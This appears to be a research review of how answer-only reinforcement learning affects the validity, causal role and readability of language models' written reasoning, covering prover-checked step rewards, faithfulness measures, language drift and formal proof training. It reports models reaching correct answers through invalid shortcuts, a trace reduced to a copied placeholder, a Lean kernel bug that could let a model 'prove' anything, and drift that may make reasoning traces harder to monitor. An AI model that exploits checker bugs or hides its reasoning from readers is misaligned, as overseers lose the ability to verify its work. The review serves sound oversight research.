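Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, tried to measure the effect of GRPO on ordinary word problems. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K and had GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, translate solutions into formal logic and label any errors. The labels cover false premises, misapplied rules, arithmetic slips and faulty formatting. A solution has "trace coherence" if its answer is correct and the judge finds no errors. Samineni and colleagues stress that this is a weaker property than validity. (In Lee and Hockenmaier's survey, the word means something else, namely that earlier steps have supplied whatever a step relies on.)

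On problems that only the trained model answered correctly, about 85% of its solutions were coherent, compared with 0% for the base model. The base model was bound to score zero because the measure counts every wrong answer as incoherent, even if the only error is in the last line. On problems that both models answered correctly, where the comparison is fairer, the trained model also did better, with up to 96% of its solutions coherent.

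Even this result depends on a poor judge, GPT-4o. Samineni and colleagues tested it on 100 solutions without errors and 25 with each of the four kinds of error, and it chose the right label 57.8% of the time. Always answering that there was no error would have scored 50%.

The judge also penalises solutions for leaving out steps. In one example from its instructions, Alice buys 3,600 acorns for $54,000, and the solution gives the price of each as $15 without writing out the division, which is labelled as an error. A model can therefore be judged more coherent just by writing out more of its working, a problem that also affects CoT-Pass@K. Because of this, and because the model is small and the problems are easy, the study is weak evidence that reward improves reasoning.

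### Answer-only reward on logic puzzles

Logic puzzles are easier to judge than word problems because the premises list everything the solver may assume. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses ProverQA, a collection of short artificial stories. In one, Hattie has moral courage, everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and Hattie gains the respect of her community if she stands up for hers. The model has to decide whether the statement that she doesn't gain respect is true or false.

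Chen, Zhou and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 such problems. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for the right answer in the right format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, judged whether the reasoning was valid.

Accuracy on the hard test problems rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the soundness rate rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. About 20% of the correct answers had valid reasoning before training and about 24% did afterward, so most of the rise in soundness came from getting more answers right.

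Many of the errors would sound reasonable in conversation. In one problem, the model read that Miracle is community-oriented, concluded that she isn't self-centred and took that to mean she is selfless, without using the premises that determine whether she is. In another, it concluded that Alvaro had overcome a challenge because he was facing adversity and was either motivated or pursuing his goals, though this didn't follow from the premises. Such associations may often lead to the right answer in stories about people, in which case the reward would reinforce them.

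### When a reward for answers favours valid steps

*Position*, a 2025 position paper by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, argues that there is little reason to expect answer-only reward to make traces more valid, since it ignores what they contain. It also reports that when the group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, those trained on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than those trained on correct traces.

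They are right that answer-only reward does not guarantee that the steps are valid. But it can favour valid steps, as it did in the rewriting language and in Wen and colleagues' DAPO run, if those steps lead to correct answers more often than invalid ones do.

Suppose a model derives its answer carefully in half its attempts at a true-or-false problem and guesses in the other half. If derivations give the correct answer 90% of the time and guesses 50%, then 70% of all answers are correct. With large groups, GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.65 and each wrong answer −1.53. The derivations average +0.44 and the guesses −0.44, so training favours derivation.

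Now suppose the derivation has 12 steps, each with a 2% chance of a slip, so it succeeds 78% of the time, while a shortcut based on everyday associations succeeds 90% of the time. The derivations then average −0.16 and the shortcuts +0.16. Training therefore makes the model less likely to begin a derivation, even though a derivation without slips is always right. Harder problems make this more likely because their derivations are longer and offer more chances to slip.

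Invalid reasoning can also persist because the model gives too few wrong answers to reveal it. If a model is right on 91% of its attempts at every problem, 47% of groups of eight attempts contain only correct answers. Under answer-only reward, those groups give no training signal, regardless of how many of their traces are valid. A model can therefore stop improving while most of its correct answers still rest on poor arguments.

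Rewarding only the final answer should work best as a check on the steps when there are many possible answers, when an early error spoils everything after it, and when the training problems are varied enough for shortcuts to fail. It works badly on true-or-false problems, on problems where errors often cancel or disappear, and on problem sets with a shared pattern the model can exploit. The model must already write some valid traces for the reward to reinforce.

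### Rewarding steps that a prover accepts

The most direct remedy is to include the steps in the reward. Chen, Zhou and Zhang first had a 7-billion-parameter model write its reasoning in English, then a complete proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard problems earned full reward, and only 4.4% on a still harder set. The proofs that Lean accepted were usually a single general-purpose command that had Lean find the argument automatically, and they had little connection to the model's English reasoning.

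Their own method, PRoSFI, requires less of the model, which writes its reasoning in English and then lists the steps in a fixed format. Each entry gives the premises or earlier steps it uses, the rule it applies and its conclusion as a logical formula. In Hattie's case, one entry uses her moral courage and the general rule about courage to conclude that she stands up for her principles. The next combines this with the rule about respect to reject the statement in the question. A prover tests each entry separately, so the model doesn't have to write proofs. Each step may use at most four premises or earlier steps, which limits how much reasoning the model can leave to the prover.

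| Output | Reward under PRoSFI | Answer-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all steps verified | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, some steps not verified | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Faulty format | 0 | 0 |

GRPO compares attempts with one another, so the effect of these values depends on the rest of the group. Suppose that two of eight attempts are correct and fully verified, four are correct but have a faulty step, and two are wrong, all in the correct format. Answer-only reward gives all six correct attempts an advantage of +0.58. PRoSFI gives +1.68 to the two verified attempts, −0.37 to the four with a faulty step and −0.95 to the two wrong ones, so the model learns to avoid invalid arguments that reach the right answer. If no attempt is fully verified, the correct ones still get a higher advantage than the wrong ones, which lets the model improve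 its answers before it can write valid arguments.

The next table gives percentages for ProverQA's hard problems and for an even harder set that Chen, Zhou and Zhang generated themselves.

| Reward | Hard, accuracy | Hard, soundness | Extra hard, accuracy | Extra hard, soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Complete Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
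| Prover-checked steps (PRoSFI) | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

Checking the steps made the reasoning far sounder without reducing accuracy, and raised accuracy by about five points on the extra-hard problems. Most of the remaining unsound outputs were correct answers with invalid reasoning. Using complete Lean proofs gave lower accuracy and soundness than answer-only reward on the extra-hard problems, but slightly higher accuracy and 11 points higher soundness on the hard problems. The paper's text nevertheless describes complete Lean proofs as worse on both measures.

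Chen, Zhou and Zhang repeated the comparison on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. Zoey is therefore a knave and Oliver a knight. They trained the models on puzzles with three to seven people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

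| People in the puzzle | Answer-only, accuracy | Answer-only, soundness | PRoSFI, accuracy | PRoSFI, soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 64.8 | 99.8 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 69.1 | 99.8 | 90.5 |
| 6 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 99.3 | 91.0 |
| 8 | 94.3 | 47.9 | 97.4 | 80.9 |

Answer-only reward led to much sounder reasoning on knights-and-knaves puzzles than on ProverQA. One likely reason is that guessing rarely works, since a puzzle with six people has 64 possible assignments of knights and knaves. The puzzles also give the model less opportunity to rely on everyday associations. On puzzles with four people, the model answered 99.8% correctly, but nearly a third of those correct answers had invalid reasoning.

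### How far to trust the judge

The soundness rates in these experiments are based on judgments by a language model, GPT-OSS-120B. Chen, Zhou and Zhang had it judge the whole output because, even when the prover accepts every step, the English reasoning may contain something that the list of steps leaves out. They checked ten of its verdicts by hand for each kind of training.

They agreed with all ten of the judge's verdicts on the answer-only model. Nine of those outputs contained errors, mostly invalid deductions. For PRoSFI, they found three outputs fully correct and five with invalid deductions. The other two had generally correct reasoning, but the judge had counted minor faults against them: an unnecessary premise in one and a misnamed rule in the other. Such strictness would make PRoSFI look worse than it is, so it can't explain PRoSFI's lead.

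However, the sample is too small to measure the judge's accuracy and may not be typical. The judge passed three of the ten PRoSFI outputs, but 76% on the hard test problems. A random sample of ten from those problems would have three or fewer passes less than 1% of the time. The researchers may have chosen outputs that were more likely to have errors, or taken them from the harder set.

Some of the gain in soundness may also come from the prompt. The PRoSFI prompt gave every premise as both an English sentence and a logical formula, and asked for the smallest possible steps. The sample prompt for answer-only training gave the premises only in English. To find out how much the prompt matters, one could train a model on the PRoSFI prompt with an answer-only reward. If its soundness stayed near 22%, nearly all of the gain would be due to the prover's checks.

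### Rewards for separate parts of an answer

Under PRoSFI, a whole attempt still receives one reward, so a single bad step counts against all the good ones. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward among the parts of a response. The model has to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. It argues for each possibility in turn, adding a Lean proof for "true" and for "false", and then gives an answer.

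The whole response earns a reward for the correct answer and format. Each part also earns its own reward for a correct verdict, an accepted proof and agreement with the final answer, and the resulting advantage applies only to that part's tokens. If a part correctly concludes that the statement is true but gives a faulty proof, it gets credit for the verdict but not for the proof or consistency. The part about "unknown" has no proof reward, because failing to prove a statement doesn't show that it is unprovable.

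The complete system's average accuracy was 1.8 to 6.4 percentage points higher than its strongest competitor's on all three models tested. For Qwen3-8B, most of the gain over the original model came from elsewhere, as the following averages over six benchmarks show.

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, problems in English | 80.7% |
| Original model, problems translated into Lean | 90.0% |
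| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| GRPO with reward for the answer and format | 92.7% |
| GRPO with separate rewards for each part | 93.7% |
| Separate rewards plus repairs during testing | 96.5% |

Translating the problems brought by far the largest gain. Random rewards then produced almost three quarters of the improvement that GRPO made with real ones, so most of that improvement can't be due to learning which answers were correct. Dividing the reward among the parts added one point, or about 16 of the 1,700 test problems. The last gain came from showing the model Lean's error messages during testing and giving it up to three more tries at a failed proof.

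*VeriLogic* measures the accuracy of answers and doesn't report how often the English reasoning is valid. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal premises, but those premises could misstate the English problem, and the English argument beside the proof could be wrong. The researchers also dropped problems whose answer is true or false from the test set unless they had an accepted proof, so the results may not apply to problems that are hard to formalize. The system is a promising way to reward parts of an argument, but its results don't show that the rewards made the reasoning more valid.

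### Learned scores for steps

Most mathematics problems don't come with a formal translation, so researchers have also trained neural networks to score the steps. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, some of these scorers learn from labels that mark steps as correct or incorrect. Others learn to predict whether a step will lead to the right answer, which Lee and Hockenmaier call utility. Rewarding utility has the same weakness as rewarding only the answer, since an invalid step can still lead to the right answer. Both kinds of scorer can also make mistakes that a model learns to exploit, which is why DeepSeek avoided them when training R1 to reason.

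Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of such a mistake. The problem is to maximise

$$\frac{wx + xy + yz}{w^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. A model assumed without justification that all four numbers are equal, and got 0.75. Its steps were orderly and its inequalities plausible, and the scorer gave the solution 0.736 out of 1. If training added such scores directly to the reward, it could teach the model to write fluent wrong solutions.

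Their method, PROGRS, uses the scores of wrong attempts only to compare them with one another. It averages the scores of the wrong attempts in a group and subtracts that average from each wrong attempt's score. The average here was 0.643, so the flawed solution's score fell to 0.093. Wrong attempts that scored below the average get a negative score, and correct attempts keep their full scores. PROGRS then adds a fraction of the resulting scores to the ordinary GRPO advantages.

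Unlike ordinary GRPO, PROGRS also lets the model learn when every attempt fails, because it still favours the attempts with better scores. On problems the model never solves, training therefore depends entirely on how well the scorer recognises good steps.

PROGRS raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH500 to 74.9% with eight attempts per problem. Answer-only reward reached 68.4% with eight attempts and 69.7% with sixteen. Without the subtraction, accuracy was 67.8%, so the raw scores didn't help on this benchmark. The result is evidence that imperfect step scores can improve answers if training limits their influence, but it doesn't show whether the steps became more valid, because Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured only accuracy. They could test validity by training a scorer for iGSM problems, where a program can check which of the steps the scorer rewards are valid.

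## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer and stays readable

A model's written reasoning can be valid without having produced the answer, and reasoning that did produce the answer can still be unreadable. A reward based only on the final answer does not depend on whether the reasoning produced it or is readable, so researchers have tried to measure how both properties change during training.

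### Cutting the trace short

To find out whether a model uses its trace, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut the trace off at each token and make the model answer at once. If the answer is as likely after a few tokens as after the whole trace, the rest of the trace made little difference. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

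$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

T is the number of tokens in the trace, p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after the full trace. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Each distribution has two outcomes, since the model either gives that answer or doesn't. The divergence is 0 when p_k equals p_T and, with natural logarithms, is at most ln 2, or about 0.69.

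Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the eventual answer is 10% after the first and second, 50% after the third and 90% after the fourth. The divergences from the final 90% are 0.368, 0.368, 0.102 and 0, so CIR is about 0.21. If the probability is already 85% after the first token and 90% after each of the other three, CIR is below 0.001.

CIR also depends on how early the decisive step comes in the trace. Suppose a model does the decisive calculation in the first ten tokens of a 100-token trace and spends the rest rechecking it. If the probability of the answer is 10% for those ten tokens and 90% afterward, CIR is only about 0.04, even though the calculation determined the answer. Without other evidence, a low score could mean either that the reasoning had little effect on the answer or that the decisive step came early.

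### Recovering the answer from the trace alone

Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a trace contains enough for another model to reach the answer. They delete any explicit statement of the answer from the trace and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o-mini, which works out an answer once with the original question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

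One of their examples involves rotating a grid of numbers by 810 degrees. In the trace, the model correctly reduces this to a 90-degree rotation and describes a procedure, but it never writes down the grid, so a verifier that can't see the question can't carry out the rotation.

Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score well without including every necessary step. A trace can also score well by restating the question, since the verifier can then solve the problem itself. They therefore made a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question. Replacing the verifier with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores.

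### What reward did on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, using 20,000 examples per task. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

Tasks with vague traces before training tended to have vague ones afterward, with a correlation of 0.62 between initial and final SR. In an extreme case, a model trained on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up with "reasoning process here" as its entire trace, a placeholder it had copied from the prompt.

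To check whether the low scores meant that the models didn't need their traces, Yu and colleagues trained separate models to answer directly. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces finished an average of 5.3 points behind the models that answered directly. On tasks where either score was high, writing a trace gave an advantage of 18 points. This comparison is stronger evidence than CIR alone, because if the traces had contained a useful calculation early on, the models that answered directly would have done worse without it.

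Many of the low-scoring tasks involve manipulating grids or bits, which a small model can apparently learn to do without relying on written reasoning. On the hardest MATH problems, by contrast, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also ended with higher SR on more tasks than the smaller one. Answer-only reward may therefore favour useful traces when a model can't easily reach the answer without them.

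A useful trace can still be invalid. One MATH problem is to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square standing on one corner, with an area of 4.5. After training, the model wrote a longer and more detailed trace that describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also gives 4.5. The trace is easy to follow but reaches the correct answer through wrong reasoning, which neither CIR nor SR is designed to detect.

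### Example traces and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they chose eight tasks with scores near zero and had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on a few of these solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then trained it with GRPO as before. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

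| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50–63% with larger sets of them. Even two examples improved the traces considerably, so the model could write usable traces once a teacher had shown it some.

The other remedy needs no example traces. Yu and colleagues found that adding either CIR or SR to the usual reward generally raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. SR also rose on the stricter version, so the models hadn't just learned to repeat the question. When the starting model almost never succeeded, the added rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, because they contain no information about how to solve the task.

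The added reward, SR, worked best at a weight of 1. At that weight, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace receives the same reward as a correct answer with an insufficient one, and the reward does not penalise false steps. One task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 1s and 0s alternate. The SR-trained model's trace derives ten swaps for each of the two possible patterns, then gives the answer as −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". Checking steps with a prover addresses validity much more directly.

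### Defining language drift

Puduppully and colleagues note that reading reasoning traces has become a key tool for overseeing AI systems, but this works only if the traces stay readable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study how models come to write in ways that people find strange or impossible to follow. A mild example from Anthropic's Claude models is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means only owners can merge. At the other extreme, they quote a fragment of reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the line "Ear illusions".

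They define a model's drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here x is a problem, P is the distribution of what people would write in response, π is the model's distribution, and the average is over problems. D_KL is the KL divergence, which in this direction is large when the model gives very little probability to things people would write. Both distributions are over the trace and the answer together.

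Sullivan and Koller prove that answer-only reward doesn't limit how far a model's written reasoning can drift from what people would write. They count any sequence of models as a training run if expected reward never falls along the way. They then construct a sequence in which the models approach always writing the trace that people would be least likely to write, followed by the best answer. The reward allows this because it doesn't depend on the trace. The theorem doesn't show that GRPO would produce such a sequence from an ordinary base model, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to where it started.

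For supervised fine-tuning, they prove that drift has a finite limit, because the training pulls the model toward a fixed set of examples. But the limit may be enormous, and fine-tuning a model on gibberish would still teach it to write gibberish. The limit depends on the largest ratio between the probability that people would write a text and the probability of that text in the training data.

### Does more reward require less readable traces?

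According to the third theorem, any limit on drift can be loosened to allow a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't limit drift without limiting performance, and suggest that models can't advance without their traces becoming harder to monitor.

The proof relies on the answers, so it holds whatever the reasoning traces look like. To earn the most reward, a model must always give the best answer, but people sometimes give others. As the model's probability of giving those other answers approaches zero, the KL divergence grows without limit.

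Suppose a model writes the same traces as people, with the same frequencies. After each trace, people give the correct answer 80% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. The table shows the drift if only the model's choice between those two answers changes.

| Chance of the wrong answer | Expected reward | Language drift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as for people) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.43 |
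| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 1.34 |
| 0.0001% | 0.999999 | 2.26 |

Drift increases with reward, as the theorem requires, but the traces never change. If the definition of drift covered only the traces, the theorem would be false, because a model could copy the human distribution of traces exactly, always give the best answer and earn the maximum reward with no drift.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can be entirely in the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that writes human-like traces would be putting correct answers after incorrect reasoning, so the words in those traces would have changed their meaning. This is a fair point about a model that keeps writing out people's mistakes, but a model could instead write the correct argument that people rarely find. That argument would be unusual but could still be in plain English.

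The theorem also lets a model attach any answer to any trace, whereas real networks have to compute their answers, often with the help of the trace. Some computations may be easier in a shorthand that people can't read, so whether traces have to become less readable is an empirical question. Sullivan and Koller say that their experiments don't test this theorem.

### Drift on grade-school problems

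Their experiments test whether drift appears when a task requires behaviour the base model lacks. They trained three small base models on GSM8K's word problems, either with DAPO or with supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions, and ran each combination of model and method five times. To measure how readable the traces were, they showed three small chat models the opening part of each trace, without the question, and had them guess the answer the trained model went on to give.

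In the table, the legibility difference is the score after RLVR minus the score after fine-tuning, added up over traces cut at different points. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to use. The last column compares checkpoints of similar accuracy.

| Base model | Accuracy before | After fine-tuning | After RLVR | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
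|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The first accuracy column counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right. The reward depended on the last answer, but the base models tended to answer and then keep inventing new problems. About two thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and only their traces became harder to use than those from the fine-tuned models.

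Sullivan and Koller also had models from the other runs read the traces. For Llama and Gemma, models trained with RLVR were worse at interpreting one another's traces than the fine-tuned models were, which suggests that each developed its own habits. If that also happens in larger models, a second copy trained on the same data might be a poor monitor of the first.

This evidence fits their hypothesis, but it compares only three models, and Qwen differs from the others in ways besides how it gained accuracy. Training the same model on problems it can already solve and on problems it can't would be a better test. The fine-tuned traces also had an advantage because they imitate GSM8K's concise solutions, a style the chat models may know well. A trace that does its decisive calculation later would score worse at the same cut-off point, even if it is readable.

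The printed examples look more clumsy or mistaken than illegible. In one Llama trace, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has two fewer, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". The step is readable and the answer is right, but the equation is false. Another trace mixes up the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. These are faults of validity or reference, though they may also make the traces harder to follow for a reader who needs to know what a number stands for.

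A model can learn new procedures without starting to reason in language that others can't read. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned to merge steps but still wrote them in a notation that a program could check, perhaps because the reward required well-formed output.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used a similar test on 12 larger open models. Weaker models received the problem and part of a larger model's trace, which they tried to finish. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, produced some of the least useful traces, but Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the most accurate, ranked first and third for usefulness. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness to weaker models was −0.35, which could be due to chance with so few models.

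### Mixing languages

The best-known change in how a reasoning model writes is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese. To prevent this in the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that were in the target language (English for an English problem).

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a test of this reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. Adding it kept the language consistent, with comparable performance in mathematics and slightly worse performance in programming. Sullivan and Koller cite the loss as consistent with their theorem, but it is small, and keeping the trace readable apparently had almost no effect on performance in mathematics.

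Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, identify RLVR as the training stage that causes most language mixing. On Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems, an ordinary Qwen chat model mixed languages in 8.8% of its responses, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model trained with RLVR, did so in 77.4%. In a smaller model, mixing increased over successive checkpoints. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although DeepSeek's account would suggest that R1-Zero mixes more. Li and colleagues think this may be because they had the models always choose the most likely next token.

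Preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words when it answered Chinese problems lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, but raised it on questions from China's college entrance examination. The model sometimes uses an English technical term because it is shorter or more precise. At other times it switches language entirely when it is stuck, often without solving the problem. Blocking language switching in a finished model is also more disruptive than training the model to work in one language, which may explain why DeepSeek's language reward had little effect on mathematics.

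Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, found no general benefit from frequent switching between languages. Across more than 80,000 traces, dense switching was associated with wrong answers, while using the right words when switching was associated with correct ones. In an earlier sample of 7,000 traces from 15 models, more fluent switching correlated with worse performance. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to treat fluent prose as a sign of good reasoning. Mixed-language traces can also be legible to a bilingual reader.

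### Unreadable text that may help

According to Sullivan and Koller, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) found that models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid traces, and that removing it considerably harmed their performance. If so, text that means nothing to a person can still help a model compute its answer.

At least some of the nonsense was probably due to a technical fault. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1 using the same code, but with a different company hosting the model. The model attempted each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning traces were.

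| Host | Average illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jose's original host | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| The other host | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. On the questions with the least legible traces, the share of incorrect answers fell from 78% to 48% with the new host. The original service was evidently running the model badly, and the gibberish had no advantage over the readable reasoning the same model could produce.

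Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's conclusions lacked good evidence. Jose still thought other results suggested that the models got some use from unreadable passages. An unreadable passage might be better than none, even if a readable one would help more. Jose also thought the results for Qwen models might depend less on the host, but wasn't confident.

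*What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, though researchers have observed it in OpenAI's models. It warns that language models are unreliable judges of illegibility, so even high scores should be checked against the text.

Reinforcement learning can lead a model to write nonsense even when there is no hosting fault. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes training distilled versions of R1 on mathematics under various settings. Several runs, especially those with a high sampling temperature, ended with high accuracy and nonsensical tokens in the traces. Those tokens may not have helped the model reach correct answers, since GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including harmless nonsense.

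## Proof checkers, code tests and frontier systems

A computer can check a proof that is far too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and reported "full confidence" in the proof the day after the announcement.

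A reward from a proof checker depends on every step of the proof, so an invalid argument can't earn credit by reaching the right conclusion. This requires that the checker work correctly and that the formal statement match the intended problem. Passing the check also doesn't show that a strategy is new, because a valid proof may use one that people have known for years.

### What an accepted proof settles

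A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that every inference follows from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or earlier results, and rejects the whole proof if any step does not. It would reject the solution that strikes out the 6s in 16/64, because no rule of arithmetic allows that step.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Shapira's show notes for *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* link to a report of a bug that allowed a proof of "False" without any extra axioms. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a model that found such a bug could "prove" anything. During training, GRPO would reinforce these proofs just like real ones, and the spread of a single trick could look like a sudden gain in mathematical ability. Running a proof through several checkers reduces this risk, because programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages and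 two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

Even a perfect kernel can accept a proof of the wrong statement. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone uses it to formalize a problem about ordinary subtraction, a model may prove a different theorem from the one intended. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports a similar warning from Anthropic that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, not whether they capture everything in the accompanying paper. A person still has to compare the formal statements with the paper, but a theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

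A formal proof can be valid without being novel. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days and producing 13 million lines. This was a great feat of formalization, but Claude did not discover the proof, since mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s.

Lean also checks only the finished proof. The model may have written many pages of false starts beforehand, and its English explanation may be wrong even when the proof is right. A model can pass the check with one general-purpose command that leaves the software to find the argument, as happened in the experiments with step-by-step prover rewards.

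### Reinforcement learning for formal proof

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training, but Lean makes it possible to reward proofs of any formally stated theorem. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, the best-known system trained this way, in July 2024. The full account, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* by Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

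The training needed many formal problems. According to Nature Asia (2025), the system automatically translated 80 million statements into formal language, then learned to prove them through reinforcement learning. Translation errors matter less here than in a published theorem, because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still valid and may be good practice. But they do harm if they make a statement trivial or its assumptions contradictory, because the system then earns reward for almost no work.

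Particle News describes AlphaProof as similar to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned board games by playing against itself. When a problem is difficult, AlphaProof generates many variants of it and continues reinforcement learning on those. For an inequality in ten variables, for instance, a variant might have only two.

This helps when the system almost never solves the target problem. Suppose it has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of proving a theorem. A thousand attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of producing a proof to reinforce. If it instead tries each of a thousand variants once, and 5% of them are easy enough to prove half the time, it gets about 25 proofs to learn from. The variants play the same role as the easy problems in Ran-Milo and colleagues' theorem, and no teacher has to write solutions.

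At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems and earned a silver-medal score. Nature Asia reports that the researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

AlphaProof is good evidence that reinforcement learning can work when the reward requires a fully valid argument. It is harder to tell how much the learning contributed to the medal score, because AlphaProof, like AlphaZero, also searches through possible steps, and a larger search can find proofs without further training. The most informative comparison would use the same amount of computing on a problem with and without training on its variants.

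*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) gets early successes another way, by dividing a theorem into smaller lemmas. Lean can check each one separately, so the model doesn't have to prove them all in one attempt. This puts into practice the saving that Foster and colleagues found in exploring one step at a time.

DeepSeek combined the proofs of these smaller goals with step-by-step reasoning from its general model, DeepSeek-V3, and used the result as starting data for reinforcement learning. The largest version of the prover, with 671 billion parameters, solved 88.9% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a set of formal competition problems. On PutnamBench, drawn from a harder university competition, it solved 49 of 658 problems, or about 7%. These proofs are much better evidence of valid reasoning than correct numerical answers. But because the prover had already learned from V3's reasoning before reinforcement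 learning began, they are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning produced the strategies.

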